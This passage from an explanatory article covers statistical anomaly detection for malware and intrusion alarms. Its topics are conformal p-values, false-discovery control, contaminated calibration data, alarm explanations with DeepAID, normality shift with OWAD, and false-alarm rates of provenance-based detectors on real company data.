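In the toy detector, a program that scores 10 is twice as far from the centre as one that scores 5, but it isn't necessarily twice as likely to be malicious. An analyst also can't compare an 8 from this detector with an 8 from another, because each detector has its own scale.

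The score also doesn't show what caused the alarm. A program that writes 11 files and opens 3 connections per minute scores 8, and so does one that writes 3 files and opens 11 connections, although an analyst would investigate them differently.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value puts scores on a common scale by comparing them with a calibration set, a collection of benign items kept out of training. If the calibration items have scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and the new item has score $s$, then

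$$p = \frac{1+\left|\{i : s_i \ge s\}\right|}{n+1}$$

Suppose there are 999 calibration items and four of them score at least as high as the new program. The program's p-value is then 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the company raises an alarm for p-values of 0.01 or below, the program triggers one.

A benign item from the same source as the calibration data has a p-value of $\alpha$ or less with probability at most $\alpha$. This guarantee follows from the same ranking argument as the earlier threshold rule. Transcendent also ranks items to compute p-values, but within a labelled class.

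The chance that a program is benign depends on how rare malware is as well as on its p-value, as in the earlier base-rate calculation. A p-value of 0.005 therefore doesn't mean that the program has a 0.5% chance of being benign.

The guarantee doesn't cover recall either. Malware that imitates normal software might score lower than 400 of the 999 calibration items, so its p-value would be about 0.4 and it would raise no alarm. Like the threshold rule's false-positive rate, the guarantee no longer holds when benign behaviour changes.

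Even for benign data, the guarantee holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, whereas a company usually has just one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use a known result for how the real false-positive rate varies between calibration sets:

$$\text{false-positive rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

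With 100 calibration items and a target of 10%, the real rate has a 5.5% chance of exceeding 15%. With 1,600 items and the same target, it has about a 0.6% chance of exceeding 12%. Lower targets need more data. With a target of 1% and 1,600 items, the real rate still has about a 3% chance of exceeding 1.5%.

Bates and colleagues also offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The adjustment lowers recall somewhat because it raises the p-values. With 1,000 calibration items, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

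### From one p-value to a list of alarms

An analyst would rather know what share of the day's alarms are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure addresses this by sorting the p-values of all $m$ items from lowest to highest. It then finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{kq}{m}$$

and flags the first $k$ items. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values, the expected share of false alarms on the list is at most $q$, again on average over calibration sets.

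When attacks are rare, this takes a very large calibration set. With 999 calibration items, no p-value can be lower than 0.001. For $m = 100{,}000$ and $q = 10\%$, the procedure flags items with that p-value only if there are at least 1,000 of them. About 100 benign programs will have that p-value by chance, so about 900 malicious ones would need to have it too. To flag one malicious program on its own, the company would need a p-value of one in a million, which requires about a million calibration items.

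The proof also assumes that benign items are independent of one another, but events on a computer often aren't, since one software update can cause thousands of odd events at once.

Combining many weak signals into one verdict is risky too. Fisher's method, a standard way to test whether a batch contains anything unusual, combines the items' p-values as if they were independent, but conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration set. With three times as many new items as calibration items, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

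### Malware in the calibration set

The calibration data may contain unnoticed malware. Suppose the calibration data in the first example included ten high-scoring malicious items in addition to the 999 benign ones. The new program's p-value would rise from 0.005 to 15/1,010, or about 0.015, and the program would no longer trigger an alarm.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that when malicious calibration items tend to score higher than benign ones, the detector usually keeps false alarms below the promised rate but misses more attacks.

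An attacker who can add low-scoring items to the calibration set can instead cause false alarms. A benign program with 15 calibration scores above its own has a p-value of 0.016 and raises no alarm. If the attacker adds 1,000 items that score lower than the program, its p-value falls to 0.008 and it raises an alarm.

To deal with anomalies that accidentally get into the calibration data, Bashari and colleagues have a person check a small number of the highest-scoring items, such as 50, and remove only the confirmed anomalies. Deleting all the highest-scoring items would increase false alarms, because some of them are benign. In their experiments, the manual check recovered many of the detections lost to contamination, especially when the target false-positive rate was low and there was little contamination.

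### Explaining an alarm without a malware class

Most tools for explaining a classifier's decision look for the features that pushed an item towards one class and away from another. A one-class detector has no malware class for this comparison. *DeepAID* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead explains why the item doesn't count as normal. It searches for a similar item that the detector classifies as normal, called a reference, and reports the differences between the two.

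For an anomaly $x$, detector score $s$ and threshold $t$, the search for the reference $x^*$ is

$$\min_{x^*}\ \lVert x^*-x\rVert_2 + \lambda\,\lVert x^*-x\rVert_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x^*)<t$$

The first part keeps the reference close to the anomaly. The second part counts the features that differ, to keep the explanation short, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The tool uses the detector's gradients to improve the reference step by step. After each step, it returns the least influential features to their original values.

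In the toy detector, a program that writes 4 files and opens 11 connections per minute scores 8.1. The detector would accept the program if it opened only 5.2 connections, so the explanation for the alarm is that it opens too many. Finding this explanation takes almost the same calculation as a feature-space evasion attack, and an attacker who saw it would learn which feature to change.

Han and colleagues applied the tool to Kitsune's alarms on botnet traffic. It attributed one alarm to about 100,000 packets from a single machine, compared with 10,000 in the reference, and to packet lengths that hardly varied. An expert could recognise this as a scan for other machines. But the example assumes the analyst already knows what the attack was, so it doesn't show that an explanation would help someone identify an unfamiliar attack.

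There is better evidence that examining alarms can reveal faults in the detector. Some of Kitsune's false alarms had correlation features of around $10^{28}$, although a correlation can't exceed 1. The researchers traced this to an approximation in Kitsune's code. Correcting it cut false alarms from 1,556 to 79, while correct alarms fell only from 66,597 to 66,476.

Analysts can also attach a verdict to an explanation, and the system then applies that verdict to similar alarms. In one test, marking ten false alarms as harmless helped cut Kitsune's false-positive rate from 8.2% to zero, though the system had also received 1,000 labelled attack records. An attacker might be able to exploit such verdicts by imitating activity that analysts have already marked as harmless.

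### Testing the explanations

To test fidelity, Han and colleagues replaced only the features named in each explanation with the reference's values and checked whether the detector then accepted the item. With ten features per explanation, about 92% of Kitsune's anomalies passed. Other explanation tools did much worse with so few features. The test favours DeepAID, though, because DeepAID searches for small changes that make the detector accept an item, which is what the test checks. The test also measures only whether the explanation matches the detector's behaviour, so an explanation can pass even when the alarm is false.

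To test stability, they explained each anomaly twice and compared the two sets of features, $A$ and $B$, using their Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two five-feature explanations share four features, their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. DeepAID was among the most stable tools, as expected, since its search has no random starting point by default. It also did best when the researchers added a little random noise to the anomalies.

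A simulated attacker then altered an anomaly slightly to try to change its explanation. The similarity between the explanations before and after stayed above 0.91 for changes of size 0.2 and fell steadily as the changes grew. Starting the search from a random point near the anomaly removed most of the attack's effect.

This attacker used a simplified, one-step version of the search, so a more careful attack might do better. The paper also lists untested attacks, such as poisoning the detector or making an anomaly unusual in so many ways that no short explanation exists. Explanations can't help with malware that never raises an alarm.

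### Telling new habits from an attack

A sudden rise in alarms may mean that an attack is under way or that normal behaviour has changed (normality shift). *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents OWAD, a system that tests for normality shift by comparing the scores of old and new data.

OWAD first converts each raw score using the false-positive rate that would result if that score were the threshold, much like computing a conformal p-value. Raw scores often bunch together, and in both datasets where the researchers compared raw with converted scores, the test missed real changes when it used the raw ones.

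The test then checks whether the difference between the old and new scores could be due to chance. It repeatedly shuffles all the scores into two new groups and counts how often these differ at least as much as the original groups. With five old scores and five new ones, there are 252 ways to divide them. If two of these give a difference that large, the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

A low p-value shows that something has changed but not whether the change is harmless. Han and colleagues state that an anomaly detector can't distinguish a harmless change from a real anomaly without labels. OWAD therefore picks out a small set of new items that account for most of the change, and an analyst checks them. OWAD then retrains the detector on the harmless ones, while limiting how much it alters the parts of the model that still describe valid old behaviour.

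The table shows results on logs from a supercomputer, where each method could use labels for at most 30% of the new data. All methods updated the detector once, in the first period.

| Method | False alarms, period 1 | Missed, period 1 | False alarms, period 3 | Missed, period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 135 | 6,585 | 39 |
| Retraining on old and new data | 2,238 | 233 | 6,213 | 28 |
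| Transcendent, adapted to one class | 1,508 | 552 | 3,237 | 106 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 | 2,519 | 35 |

The researchers also tried OWAD on event logs from a Chinese power-grid company and reported three representative devices:

| Device | False alarms, week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | no shift found |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
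| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

On device B, the number of users and their file transfers had changed greatly. On device C, a system update had changed the order in which services started. An analyst could confirm such causes from other records, which are stronger evidence than the scores alone. An operator took around half an hour to check about 200 log entries for one device.

The trial showed that OWAD reduced false alarms, but because it included no known attacks, it did not show whether the updated detectors would still catch an intruder. The researchers left deliberate attacks and wrong labels to future work. Both matter because an analyst who mistakes an intruder's activity for a change in normal behavior would train the detector to accept it.

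### Alarms on real company computers

*How Far Should We Need to Go* gives an idea of how many alarms an analyst might face. It tested five provenance-based detectors, with default settings, on data from users of two security services, one covering about 5,000 Windows users and the other about 10,000 Linux users.

The table shows average results for two real attacks. In the first, intruders used a cloud server to mine cryptocurrency. In the second, an intruder was stealing information from a Windows computer and had been there since before the training data began. Nodlink counts processes, while the other detectors count all kinds of node.

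| Detector | Mining: malicious items found | Mining: false alarms | Theft: malicious items found | Theft: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 39.5% | 116,374 | 3.1 of 16 | 7,200 |
| FLASH | 0.3% | 9,668 | 4 of 16 | 6,122 |
| Orthrus | 0.03% | 9 | 0 of 16 | 16 |
| Kairos | 1.6% | 28,302 | 2 of 16 | 5,320 |
| Nodlink | 86.2% | 39,830 | 11.4 of 12 | 1,543 |

Nodlink found most of both attacks, but in the theft case fewer than one alarm in a hundred was correct. It did well on the mining attack because the intruders had encoded their commands to hide their meaning, and encoded commands were rare on that server. Orthrus raised few alarms, and in the mining case half of them were correct on average, but in a separate count all six of its alarms were false.

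Clean training data didn't solve the problem. When Nodlink was trained on records from a clean test machine instead of the victim's contaminated records, it found fewer of the thief's processes and raised 9,080 false alarms. In a separate test with a staged attack, training on data from another user's computer lowered the five detectors' average AUC from 87% to 60%. A calibration set from one computer may be just as unsuitable for another.

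The researchers also examined a computer whose activity changed every day. They trained the detectors on one day and tested them on the following week, when there were no attacks. Three of the five had false-positive rates above 23%. The false alarms had three causes:

- Some activities were in the training data but rare, such as one Windows process that ran over 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information.
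- Others were new, such as downloading many images during an online meeting.
- Sometimes only details such as file names, command options or network addresses had changed.

Grouping processes that behave alike produced about a third as many groups as false alarms, so an analyst who checked one process per group would do about a third of the checks. Automatically dismissing every group of more than 20 processes cut Nodlink's false-positive rate from about 25% to 10%.

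Automatically dismissing large groups of repeated alarms could be dangerous, because attacks can also set off the same alarm many times. In the mining case, Nodlink's 27,329 correct alarms came from only 112 distinct programs or other items, each flagged 244 times on average. Dismissing large groups might have discarded much of the evidence of the attack.

All the data come from one organisation, and the researchers can't release them for privacy and security reasons, so outsiders can't check the labels or repeat the tests. The researchers also found the attacks by investigating alerts from their own rule-based system, so attacks that those rules missed could not be included.
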